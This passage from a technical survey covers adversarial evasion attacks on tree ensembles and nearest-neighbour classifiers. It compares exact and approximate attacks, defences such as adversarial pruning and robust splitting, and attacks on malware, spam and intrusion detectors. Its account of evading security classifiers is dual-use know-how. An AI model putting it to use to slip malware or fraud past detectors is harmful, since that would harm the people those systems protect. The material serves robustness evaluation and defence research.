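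Kantchelian and colleagues had already computed exact radii for larger ensembles in 2016. They trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked each on the same 100 images, which all seven classified correctly. The tree ensembles were a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a random forest with 80 trees of depth up to 22. The other five were two linear classifiers, a neural network with three hidden layers, a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary, and a shallow network that takes the highest of 30 linear scores for each digit.

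The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under all four distances (L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity), and under L1 and L2 negligible changes were enough. They were also among the most accurate models, with error rates of 0.25 and 0.20 per cent. The linear classifiers had an error rate of 1.5 per cent but were harder to attack.

The solver found optimal attacks on five of the models. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues used gradient descent and other heuristics, which give only upper bounds on the radius. The support vector machine looked like the most robust model overall, but a better attack might have changed that. The radii for the tree ensembles and the linear and shallow models are all exact, so a better attack could not change how they compare.

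The results cover only one easy task and 100 images, but they show that lacking a gradient does not make trees safe. Among the linear classifiers, the one whose training favoured a few large weights was much easier to attack, because a small change to a heavily weighted pixel shifts the score a lot.

### Larger boosted ensembles

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison to evaluate their LT-Attack, which improves an adversarial example by changing one leaf at a time. The comparison included the approximate region-based attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and Cube. HopSkipJump is a label-only attack that uses batches of queries to estimate which way to move along the border. Cube, by Andriushchenko and Hein, randomly moves a few features to the edge of the permitted range and keeps the moves that bring the model's score closer to a mistake.

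The table gives average L-infinity changes for boosted ensembles with ordinary training. All features run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Trees, depth | Approx. region-based | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | LT-Attack | Exact (MILP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4, 6 | 0.247 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| Diabetes | 20, 5 | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
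| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000, 4 | 0.963 | 0.480 | 0.277 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| Ijcnn | 60, 8 | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 400, 8 | 0.983 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400, 8 | 0.607 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| Web spam | 100, 8 | 0.051 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Covtype | 160, 8 | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
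| Higgs | 300, 8 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

(The ten-class models for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have 200 trees per class, and each attack involves the trees of two classes.)

On MNIST, LT-Attack took 0.237 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the MILP, and its changes averaged 2.07 times the optimum. Cube took 4.42 seconds and its changes averaged 4 times the optimum, while Sign-OPT took 3.7 seconds and its changes averaged 13.93 times the optimum. HopSkipJump's changes averaged 8.36 times the optimum. Its running time is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues give 1.8 seconds in their introduction and 28.7 seconds in their results, and note that it fluctuates.

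These ratios are approximate. They match the rounded averages in the table, and the MILP was so slow on MNIST that its average covers only 50 images, compared with 500 for the other attacks. On Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, LT-Attack's average and the optimum both round to 0.004, so they could still differ by almost 30 per cent. LT-Attack was far faster, taking 0.036 seconds per Higgs input compared with 52 minutes for the MILP.

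LT-Attack beat the approximate region-based attack on all nine datasets, by 5 per cent on breast cancer, with 4 trees, and by a factor of 34 on MNIST. The region-based attack ranked last on every dataset except breast cancer, although it had matched a label-only attack on Yang and colleagues' forests.

The number of trees probably explains most of this. With 400 trees, the region around a training image tends to be tiny, so its closest point to the input is almost the training image itself. Images of two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so the L-infinity distance is close to 1. With only 4 trees, the region extends much further from the training image, and its nearest edge may be close to the input.

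The region-based attack was slightly faster than LT-Attack on the three smallest datasets. On Higgs, however, it had to search 10.5 million training records and took 55 seconds per input.

LT-Attack also came closest to the optimum under L1 and L2. Cube's results under these norms are not a fair test, because Cube minimises only the L-infinity change and Zhang and colleagues measured its output in the other norms.

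They also tested how many alternatives an attack should consider at each step, using L2 distance on MNIST, where the smallest possible change averaged 0.043. Moving one feature at a time past a threshold gave an average change of 0.229. Changing one leaf at a time, as LT-Attack does, reduced it to 0.108. A more exhaustive version, which tried moving the input into every leaf of every tree, reached 0.081 but took 2.37 seconds per image instead of 0.105. These runs left out the small random changes that LT-Attack normally makes when it gets stuck. With them, LT-Attack averaged 0.072, which beat the exhaustive version in a tenth of the time.

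### Attacking one ensemble thousands of times

People who test a model usually attack it on thousands of inputs, and some real attackers would too. A scammer may need to get many domain names past the same filter. The attacks described so far start from scratch for each input. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), Cascioli, Devos and colleagues use the results of earlier attacks to speed up later ones.

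Their method relies on the fact that attacks on the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. They made 10,000 adversarial examples with the MILP for MNIST digits and another 10,000 for web spam. In both cases, fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5 per cent of the examples. The method finds these features as follows:

1. Attack 100 inputs with the full method, and count how often each feature changes.
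2. Select the 5 per cent of features that change most often, and freeze all the others at the input's own values.
3. Attack another 100 inputs this way. Whenever the narrowed search fails, run the full search to see whether it missed an adversarial example.
4. If a statistical test cannot show with 90 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 25 per cent, select more features and test again. The share rises to 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and finally to 40 per cent without a further test.

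Freezing features makes the trees smaller. If a tree tests whether a person is under 50 and the input's age is frozen at 55, the attacker can delete the test and the under-50 branch, which the input can't reach. The MILP then has fewer variables, and Veritas, which builds leaf tuples with the most promising first, has fewer leaves to choose from.

The smaller trees give the same output as the full ones for any input with the frozen values, so every adversarial example the narrowed search finds also works on the full model. If it finds none, an example that changes a frozen feature may still exist, and the attacker can fall back on the full search.

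Cascioli and colleagues tested this on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features, attacking up to 10,000 inputs per model. They set a maximum L-infinity change for each dataset and checked whether an attack existed within that limit.

| Ensemble | Average speed-up, narrowed search only | Average speed-up, with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Random forest | 9.4 times | 3.5 times |
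| Forest with robust training | 11.4 times | 4.9 times |

For XGBoost on MNIST, the MILP took 23.9 minutes for all 10,000 images. Narrowing the search cut this to 3.4 minutes, or 4.7 with the fallback. Veritas's time fell from 48 seconds to 19, or 22 with the fallback. The smallest gain was for Veritas on a forest trained on vehicle data, where the fallback version was 1.1 times as fast as the full search.

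On average, the narrowed search alone found an attack for 90 per cent of the inputs known to have one. It kept only 17 per cent of the features. It wrongly concluded that there was no attack in 7.5 per cent of cases on average, and 17.1 per cent at worst. It also ran out of time on some inputs, as its limit was one second with the MILP and a tenth of a second with Veritas. On the vehicle forest, false conclusions and timeouts together reduced its success rate to 67 per cent.

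Narrowing the search also makes the adversarial examples more distant. In an earlier version of the paper, Cascioli and colleagues report the average distances for the MILP, which returns the closest example when it searches all the features. On MNIST with XGBoost, narrowing the search raised the average from 0.008 to 0.030. With the fallback, the average was still 0.029, because the fallback runs only when the narrowed search finds nothing. Across the ten datasets, the narrowed search multiplied the XGBoost averages by between 1.3 and 3.8.

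Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Someone measuring how often a model withstands attacks of a fixed size can use the fallback version without changing the result. Someone collecting adversarial examples for training can use the narrowed search alone and ignore the misses. But anyone estimating the robustness radius should search all the features, or the model will look more robust than it is.

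The method did not bring consistent gains on datasets with fewer than 25 features or with only categorical features. Cascioli and colleagues tested only L-infinity attacks.

### Why depth, number of trees and norm matter

Zhang and colleagues' results for the two ten-class image datasets show how much the ensemble type and the norm affect both the solver and the approximate attack. The ratios compare LT-Attack's average change with the optimum.

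| Ensemble and norm | MILP time, MNIST | Ratio, MNIST | MILP time, Fashion-MNIST | Ratio, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted, L1 | 57 s | 1.65 | 70 s | 1.44 |
| Boosted, L2 | 33 s | 1.67 | 49 s | 1.49 |
| Boosted, L-infinity | 375 s | 2.07 | 15 min | 2.15 |
| Forest, L2 | 4.6 s | 1.00 | 7.4 s | 1.00 |
| Forest, L-infinity | 21 s | 1.11 | 34 s | 1.13 |

L-infinity was the hardest norm for both methods. It was probably hard for the solver because, once the attacker has changed one pixel by 0.01, changing all the others by up to 0.01 does not increase the distance, so many combinations of leaves stay possible. Under L1 and L2, each further change adds to the distance, so the solver can reject combinations sooner.

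LT-Attack has a different problem under L-infinity. When several features share the largest change, moving only one of them closer to its original value does not reduce the distance. The attack would have to move all of them closer at once, which may require changing more than one leaf. Such ties are common enough that Zhang and colleagues use the L2 distance to choose between equally good moves.

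With more trees, LT-Attack has more chances to get stuck in a suboptimal leaf tuple. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it always ended in the optimal tuple on breast cancer, with 4 trees. Its typical result differed from the optimum in 33 leaves on MNIST, with 400 trees, and in 172 leaves on the digits 2 and 6, with 1,000 trees. But a wrong leaf does not always increase the distance much. The number of features seems to matter more. Under L-infinity, the ratio of LT-Attack's distance to the optimal distance was between 1.49 and 2.15 on the three boosted ensembles with 784 features, and at most 1.25 on the other six.

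Tree depth can affect the solver's running time more than the number of trees does. The MILP took 29 seconds per image for the 1,000 trees of depth 4 and 375 seconds for the 400 trees of depth 8. A tree has at most 16 leaves at depth 4 and 256 at depth 8, so the 400 deeper trees can have over six times as many leaves in total. The two models also do different tasks, so depth may not explain the whole difference. When Cascioli and colleagues varied depth and the number of trees separately on MNIST, the full search took longer as either increased, while the narrowed search slowed down much less. For Veritas on random forests, the full search slowed down sharply between 75 and 100 trees.

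Results on whether forests are easier to attack than boosted ensembles seem to conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the MILP was much faster on forests than on boosted ensembles, and the two had the same depth on most datasets. In Cascioli and colleagues' tests, the MILP was slower on forests for eight of the ten datasets, even though they had cut the forests to 25 trees and the boosted ensembles had up to 50. Depth probably explains the difference, because the trees in Cascioli and colleagues' forests had depth 10 and up to 1,024 leaves, while their boosted trees had at most 64 leaves.

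Limiting depth can also make a forest less accurate. Zhang and colleagues' forest for telling the digits 2 and 6 apart had trees of depth 4 and was 96.3 per cent accurate. Kantchelian and colleagues' forest, with depths of up to 22, reached 99.8 per cent on the same task. LT-Attack's near-perfect results on forests may therefore not hold for the deeper forests that people would prefer to use.

The MILP finished on all nine of Zhang and colleagues' forests, taking at most 72 seconds per input on average. Yang and colleagues' forests were no deeper than five, so the MILP could probably have found many of the exact radii that they considered infeasible to compute, although they used different image features.

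### Which attack to use

An evaluator with full access to the model should try an exact solver first. The newer solvers described earlier nearly always finished on tabular data with shallow trees, so the main advantage of an approximate attack there is speed. For deeper ensembles and images, LT-Attack has the smallest measured distances among the fast methods, but its upper bounds can be about twice the true radius.

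Veritas is a better choice when the question is only whether an attack of a given size exists. Cascioli and colleagues found that it was 25 to 60 times as fast as LT-Attack on four datasets, with the same success rate. For 10,000 MNIST inputs, Veritas took 0.8 minutes and LT-Attack took 48. But in this mode, Veritas searches for the example that the model misclassifies most confidently, not the closest one. With a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, its examples were 0.291 away on average, while the exact minimum distance averaged 0.008. Those distances are of little use for estimating the radius unless the evaluator repeats the search with smaller limits.

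The approximate region-based attack is hard to recommend for ensembles with more than a few trees. An attacker who cannot see the model still needs label-only attacks, but these can overstate the model's robustness by a factor of ten or more.

Recent work has not compared all these options directly. Rajhans and Khawarev tested ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on random forests and XGBoost in 2026, but none of these attacks uses the trees' structure. The newer exact solvers were tested on tabular data under L1, whereas Cascioli and colleagues tested Veritas and the MILP under L-infinity. Running LT-Attack, Veritas and the newer solvers on the same deep forests, with the same norm and time limit, would show where exact search stops being practical.

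## Testing defences with region-based attacks

A good defence increases the distance an attacker has to move an input. For 1-NN and single decision trees, the exact attack measures this distance, so running it before and after the defence shows whether the classifier became harder to fool. With more neighbours or more trees, the measured distance may also grow because the defence made the attack worse at finding close adversarial examples.

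### Pruning the training data

Classifiers that rely on nearby training points have complicated boundaries wherever points of different classes lie close together. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a defence called adversarial pruning, which removes the fewest training points needed to keep any two points with different labels at least 2r apart, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. The user chooses r, the size of attack that the classifier should withstand.

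The seven training points on a line from earlier show the effect of pruning. The blue points are at 0, 1 and 3, and the red points are at 2, 6, 7 and 8. With r = 0.75, points of different classes must be at least 1.5 apart. The red point at 2 is too close to the blue points at 1 and 3, and removing it resolves both conflicts. Under 1-NN, the input at 0.5 was only 1 away from the red area around 2. After pruning, the closest red area starts at 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, so the radius rises from 1 to 4. However, a new red input at 2 is now labelled blue.

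Finding the smallest set of training points to remove is a graph problem. Each training point is a node, and two points are connected if they have different labels and are too close together. At least one endpoint of every connection must be removed. A matching is a set of connections that share no endpoints, so each connection in it requires a separate removal, and the total number of removals is at least the size of the largest matching. With two classes, the graph is bipartite, meaning that every connection runs from one class to the other. In a bipartite graph, that many removals are always enough, and a standard algorithm finds the largest matching in time proportional to m√n for n points and m connections.

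This shortcut fails with three or more classes. If three points from three different classes are all close to one another, only one pair can be matched, but two points must be removed. Finding the smallest set of points to remove is then NP-hard. A greedy algorithm removes at most twice as many points as necessary, and the remaining classes are still 2r apart.

For 1-NN, pruning guarantees a robustness radius of at least r at every remaining training point if the classifier and attacker use the same distance metric. An attacker who moves such a point by less than r leaves it closer to its original position than to any point of another class, all of which are still more than r away. The guarantee doesn't cover Yang and colleagues' experiments, which use L-infinity for pruning and attacks but L2 for finding neighbours. Suppose two points of different classes differ by 0.6 in one feature and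 by 0.1 in each of 24 others. They are far enough apart for pruning with r = 0.3 to keep both, but each is only 0.1 under L-infinity from the L2 boundary between them.

### The classifier that pruning imitates

The Bayes optimal classifier, which gives every input its most likely label, is as accurate as any classifier can be but may still be easy to attack. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, give an example with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The more likely label alternates so quickly that both labels occur within r of every input, so an attack of size r always succeeds against this classifier. In the same example, a classifier that always returns the same label withstands every attack and is right half the time.

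Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri combine accuracy and robustness in a measure called astuteness. A classifier's astuteness at r is the probability that it labels a new input correctly and has a robustness radius of at least r at that input. In the example, the Bayes optimal classifier has astuteness 0 and the constant classifier has astuteness 1/2.

Yang and colleagues call the classifier with the highest possible astuteness r-optimal. To construct it, they choose a set of inputs $S_j$ for each label j:

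$$\text{maximise } \sum_j \Pr[x \in S_j \text{ and } y = j] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(S_i, S_j) \ge 2r \;\text{ for all } i \neq j.$$

The r-optimal classifier then gives label j to everything within r of $S_j$.

No classifier can do better. For any classifier, let $S_j$ be the set of inputs that it labels j with a radius of at least r. Two inputs from different sets are at least 2r apart, because otherwise their midpoint would be less than r from both and would need two labels. The sets therefore satisfy the constraint, so the sum, which equals the classifier's astuteness, cannot exceed the maximum. With r = 0, the construction gives the Bayes optimal classifier.

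Adversarial pruning solves the same problem on the training set, under the same separation constraint, but it maximises the number of points it keeps rather than a probability.

### What more data can guarantee

More training data does not by itself make an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier robust. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that if k is fixed and both labels are possible around an input, the input's robustness radius shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Suppose a tenth of the training points near a blue input are red. The chance that three neighbours are all red is one in a thousand, but a large enough training set has thousands of separate groups of three close to the input, and the attacker needs only one all-red group. Accuracy can stay high because few ordinary inputs fall near these groups.

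The same paper shows that the robustness of k-NN converges to that of the Bayes optimal classifier if k grows fast enough, but the required k is too large for practical use. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri therefore proposed a defence for 1-NN. It keeps every training point whose label is confidently supported by the surrounding points, then removes as few of the other points as possible to separate the classes. They considered simply keeping the largest separated subset, as adversarial pruning does, but rejected this as unstable even with large training sets.

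Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later proved that, after adversarial pruning, k-NN approaches the highest possible astuteness as the training set grows, for k = 1 or any k that grows more slowly than the training set. Instability may affect which points survive pruning, but it does not prevent this convergence. The theorem allows a radius slightly below r, because a finite sample may not reveal a gap that is exactly 2r wide.

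The theorem covers nearest neighbours and some related methods that weight the training points without using their labels. It does not cover ordinary decision trees, which use the labels to choose their tests. Separated data alone does not guarantee robustness, as the histogram classifier shows. This classifier divides the space into ever smaller cubes and takes a vote in each, with a default label for empty cubes. Suppose positive inputs lie between 0 and 0.25, negative inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, and the default is negative. The empty space between 0.25 and 0.5 then gets the negative label right up to the edge of the positive class.

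*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* uses exact attacks to test 1-NN and the histogram classifier on two interlocking half-moons. As the training set grew, astuteness at radius 0.1 on noiseless data approached 1 for 1-NN and 0.5 for the histogram. On noisy data, after pruning, it approached 0.8 for 1-NN and 0.7 for the histogram.

Using a single r for the whole dataset is a weakness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, point out that a large r reduces accuracy where the classes are close together, while a small r provides less protection than is possible where they are far apart. They propose a different ideal classifier, which agrees with the Bayes optimal classifier wherever data can occur and gives any other point the label of the nearest place where data can occur. It loses no accuracy, and its margins adapt to the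 data. They prove that k-NN converges to this ideal if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n, and that it can fail to converge if k grows no faster than log n. However, the ideal offers little protection where the likely label alternates quickly, because it allows no loss of accuracy for the sake of robustness.

### Rival defences

Adversarial training is the standard defence for neural networks. The trainer attacks each training point, adds the altered copy with its original label, and retrains. This can make 1-NN less robust. Suppose a blue training point is at 1 and a red one is at 2, so the border is at 1.5. The attack creates a blue copy just above 1.5 and a red copy just below it. After retraining, an input at 1 is about 0.25 from a red area, instead of 0.5.

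*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang, Boning and Hsieh, 2019) introduced robust splitting, which changes how a decision tree chooses its tests. Ordinary training picks the feature and threshold that best separate the classes. Robust splitting picks the feature and threshold that separate them best in the worst case, given that an attacker can move every training point within ε of the threshold to either side. In the paper's illustration with ten points, the best ordinary test classifies eight correctly, but an attacker can make it misclassify all ten. Another test classifies only seven correctly, but still does so under attack.

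Finding the exact worst case means deciding, for each point near the threshold, which side the attacker would choose. This is too slow to repeat for every possible test, so the method approximates it. For boosted trees it considers only four cases: the attacker leaves the points alone, moves them all left, moves them all right, or moves each one to the opposite side.

### The defence score

Yang and colleagues measure a defence by how much it increases the average perturbation that an attack needs:

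$$\text{defence score} = \frac{\text{average perturbation after the defence}}{\text{average perturbation before the defence}}.$$

A score of 2 means that the attack has to change inputs twice as much, and a score below 1 means that the defence made the classifier easier to attack. Yang and colleagues used L-infinity and the same nine datasets as before, with r = 0.3 for pruning and the same limit for adversarial training and robust splitting. The table covers the two classifiers that the exact attack can handle. (For adversarial training on the large datasets, they used the approximate attack.)

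| Dataset | 1-NN, adversarial training | 1-NN, earlier defence | 1-NN, pruning | Tree, adversarial training | Tree, robust splitting | Tree, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.64 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.36 | 5.86 | 2.37 |
| Cancer | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Covtype | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 1.47 | 2.73 | 4.51 |
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 0.93 | 1.53 | 2.22 |
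| T-shirts and shirts | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.57 |
| Dresses and sandals | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 3.03 | 2.06 |
| Fourclass | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 3.04 |
| Halfmoon | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 2.58 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 3.97 | 1.32 |

Pruning scored above 1 in every test. For 1-NN, it matched the earlier defence on four datasets and beat it on the other five. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had tested the earlier defence only against attacks that can miss the closest adversarial example, so these results are also better evidence that it works.

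On single trees, pruning beat robust splitting on six datasets, but robust splitting scored three times as high on the digits. Neither method had its setting tuned to each dataset, whereas *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* used values of ε from 0.05 to 0.3 depending on the dataset. Adversarial training scored above 1 on six of the nine datasets for single trees and on six for forests, so Yang and colleagues' statement that it usually scores below 1 is true only for nearest neighbours.

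### What the score leaves out

The defence score does not account for accuracy, so a classifier that always returns the same label would get an infinite score. The next table gives the accuracy on 200 test inputs before and after pruning with r = 0.3.

| Dataset | Training points kept | 1-NN accuracy | Tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 93% | 0.805 → 0.820 | 0.855 → 0.835 |
| Cancer | 98% | 0.950 → 0.950 | 0.930 → 0.965 |
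| Covtype | 71% | 0.725 → 0.685 | 0.715 → 0.680 |
| Diabetes | 67% | 0.695 → 0.660 | 0.715 → 0.670 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 61% | 0.800 → 0.765 | 0.805 → 0.770 |
| Dresses and sandals | 87% | 1.000 → 0.980 | 0.995 → 0.940 |
| Fourclass | 68% | 1.000 → 0.750 | 0.900 → 0.680 |
| Halfmoon | 57% | 0.920 → 0.840 | 0.950 → 0.670 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 86% | 0.975 → 0.965 | 0.975 → 0.955 |

With so few test inputs, differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance, but the accuracy losses on Fourclass and Halfmoon are far larger. Pruning tripled the perturbation needed to fool 1-NN on Fourclass, but the classifier went from making no mistakes on the test inputs to getting a quarter of them wrong. The gain on the cancer data was smaller but more useful, since the attack needed 41 per cent larger changes and accuracy stayed the same.

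The highest 1-NN defence score, 4.69 on Diabetes with r = 0.3, came with an accuracy of 66.0 per cent, no better than always naming the majority class. Yang and colleagues also tried r = 0.5, and the pruned 3-NN classifier then gave every Diabetes input the same label and was right for 66.0 per cent of the test inputs. With r = 0.3, the random forest also had an accuracy of 66.0 per cent, 3-NN had 65.5 and the single tree 67.0. These pruned classifiers still used both labels, but they were hardly more accurate than a constant classifier. Pruning had probably removed most of the minority class. With r = 0.5, the 1-NN defence score rose to 10.71, while its accuracy stayed at 66.0 per cent.

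An r of 0.5 is extreme for features that run from 0 to 1, because any two points of different classes must then differ by the full range of at least one feature. With this r, the classifiers were only 48 to 57 per cent accurate on Fourclass, Halfmoon and the T-shirts and shirts. A smaller r can work much better. On Halfmoon with 1-NN, r = 0.1 gave a score of 2.60 and an accuracy of 91.5 per cent, whereas r = 0.3 raised the score only to 2.78 and cut the accuracy to 84.0 per cent.

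The choice of test inputs can also inflate the score. The average covers only correctly classified inputs, and Yang and colleagues draw these separately for the original and the defended classifier. If the defended classifier misclassifies inputs near the border, those inputs drop out of its average, which rises even if no remaining input is safer. Averaging over inputs that both classifiers label correctly would avoid this. Astuteness also avoids it, because it counts every misclassified input as a failure.

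### When only an approximate attack is available

A worse attack can raise the score for 3-NN and random forests, where Yang and colleagues used the approximate region-based attack, but not for 1-NN and single trees. Their pruning scores ranged from 1.13 to 3.31 for 3-NN and from 1.04 to 3.59 for forests.

Pruning is especially likely to weaken this attack because the attack searches only regions that contain training points of another class. Pruning removes the ones closest to the input's own class, so the attack has fewer regions to search, and those left tend to be further from the input.

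In the seven-point example with 3-NN, pruning moves the true border from 3.5 to 4. The radius at 0.5 therefore rises from 3 to 3.5, so the true score for this input is 3.5/3, or about 1.17. The published attack does not check labels, so it would return a false distance of 1 before pruning. Pruning removes the red point at 2, and the attack then returns 5, which would give a measured score of 5. If the attacker checked the labels, the attack would return 5 both times, and the resulting score of 1 would not show the real improvement.

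A weak attack can understate a defence's benefit on real data too. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* measures the gain from robust splitting for boosted ensembles on five datasets, and the gain was larger under the exact MILP than under a label-only attack every time. On the digits 2 and 6, robust splitting raised the average perturbation found by the label-only attack from 0.168 to 0.406, a factor of 2.42, and the true minimum from 0.064 to 0.315, a factor of 4.92. The label-only attack gave the smaller factor because it overestimated the original model's robustness more than the defended model's.

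An evaluator can sometimes prove that a defence helps without knowing the exact average radius before or after it. The evaluator divides a lower bound on the average radius after the defence by an upper bound on the average before it. The result cannot exceed the true ratio, so if it is above 1, the defence has increased the average radius on the tested inputs. For k-NN under L2, the single-bisector formula gives the lower bound.

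### Training against one norm

Kantchelian and colleagues tried adversarial boosting, a form of adversarial training for boosted ensembles. Before adding each tree, they used a fast greedy search to alter up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image. The search repeatedly makes the single-pixel change that most harms the current model's score. They then trained the new tree on both the original and the altered images. In 1,000 rounds, they trained the model for telling 2s from 6s on more than 11 million altered images.

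Its error rate was 0.20 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for the ordinary boosted model, although its trees had to be deeper. It appeared more robust than every other model in the comparison under L0, but it was easier to attack than the ordinary boosted model under L1, L2 and L-infinity.

The hardened model's losses under the other norms are more certain than its gain under L0. The solver could not finish on this model even after a day per image, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best attack it found within an hour. The reported distances are therefore upper bounds on the smallest change that evades the model. A better attack could shrink the L0 gain but could only increase the losses.

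*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* suggests that the early trees stay vulnerable because boosting never changes trees already in the ensemble, so altered images from later rounds affect only later trees. Robust splitting protects every tree, including the first. The attack used in training also limited only the number of changed pixels, so training did little to make the model resistant to small changes spread over many pixels.

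### Ensembles that are easy to check

A defence can make exact evaluation harder, as the hardened boosted model shows. Some researchers therefore train ensembles that a verifier can check quickly. Calzavara and colleagues, for example, train large-spread forests, whose trees keep their thresholds on each feature far apart. These forests were sometimes less accurate than ordinary ones and in several cases equally accurate, but always well above the majority-class rate. They were also generally more robust, because one small change is less likely to cause errors in several trees at once. Verification took only seconds on ordinary hardware, but training is efficient only for moderately sized forests or small perturbations.

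*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea from majority votes to boosted ensembles. In experiments on public datasets, the paper's ensembles were about as accurate as those built with the best existing methods and could be verified efficiently, whereas verification of ordinary ensembles did not scale to larger models.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compared eight training methods using exact MILP checks. It used a different perturbation size for each dataset, intended to make an ordinary forest lose a tenth of its correct predictions. The L-infinity limits ranged from 0.06 on German credit data to 0.00015 on fraud data, far below the 0.3 that Yang and colleagues used for every dataset. Each cell in the table gives the median accuracy without and with an attack. Groot is a fast form of robust splitting, "robust forest" uses an approximation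 from the original robust-splitting work, and "robust boosting" is Andriushchenko and Hein's method.

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Groot forest | Robust forest | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.83 |
| Ionosphere | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| German credit | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
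| Adult income | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| Malware | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Fraud | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.78 |

Robust training made a large difference on the malware and fraud data and little or none on the wine, credit and income data. On those three, an ordinary forest did about as well once its settings, such as tree depth, had been tuned for both accuracy and robustness. The fraud result is puzzling because an ordinary forest should lose about a tenth of its correct predictions at the perturbation limit used, but the one in the comparison lost 87 per cent. The paper also warns that a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the majority class, the same problem as on Diabetes. An accuracy of 0.78 both with and without an attack could arise this way, and the class proportions would be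 needed to rule it out.

Robust boosting took 47 minutes to train on the fraud data, whereas a Groot forest took 2.5 seconds. But Groot and robust forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, and boosted models were generally faster to verify than forests. Verification time also matters during tuning, because every candidate model has to be checked. Preliminary runs with Zhang and colleagues' faster approximate attack gave inconsistent results, so the comparison used the exact solver and checked each candidate on only a small sample of the data.

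## Attacks on security data, where features cannot move freely

An attacker can change each pixel of an image independently, but a network intrusion detector may receive a connection's total bytes, duration and bytes per second. If a region-based attack raises only the bytes per second, no real connection matches the result, because that rate must equal the total bytes divided by the duration.

### From features back to a real object

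Security software turns an email, program or transaction into a list of features before classifying it. An attacker must do the reverse and build an object with the features that the attack found. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). Several objects can share the same features, and some lists of features match no object. Editing a program to change one feature may also change others.

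Pierazzi and colleagues set four requirements for a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the edits, the edited object must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person, and the edits must survive any processing before classification, such as the removal of unused code. Pierazzi and colleagues test the second requirement on examples, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on malware detectors, uses the same four requirements.

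Evasion is still practical under these requirements. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues altered malware to evade both a research classifier and a hardened version of it, and each altered app took minutes to produce.

### Which rules fit the region's program

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) sorts the rules on features into four kinds: features that cannot change, limits on values, types of value (continuous, discrete or categorical) and relations between features. For the region-based attack, the important property of a rule is whether it is linear.

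| Rule | Example | Fit with a region's program |
|---|---|---|
| A feature cannot change | A credit bureau's record | Linear |
| A feature can only increase | Function calls in a program | Linear |
| One feature cannot exceed another | Open accounts and total accounts | Linear |
| Some changes cost more than others | Renting a server or registering a domain | Linear |
| A feature is a whole number | Packets sent | Needs a whole-number variable |
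| Exactly one of K features is on | Card type | Needs whole-number variables |
| A feature is a ratio of two others | Bytes per second | Neither, unless the divisor stays fixed |
| The object must still work | Malware that still runs | Neither |

To include unequal costs, the attacker splits each change into an increase $u_j$ and a decrease $v_j$, each with its own cost per unit:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_j \left(c_j^{+}u_j + c_j^{-}v_j\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_i(x+u-v)\le b_i,\quad u,v\ge 0.$$

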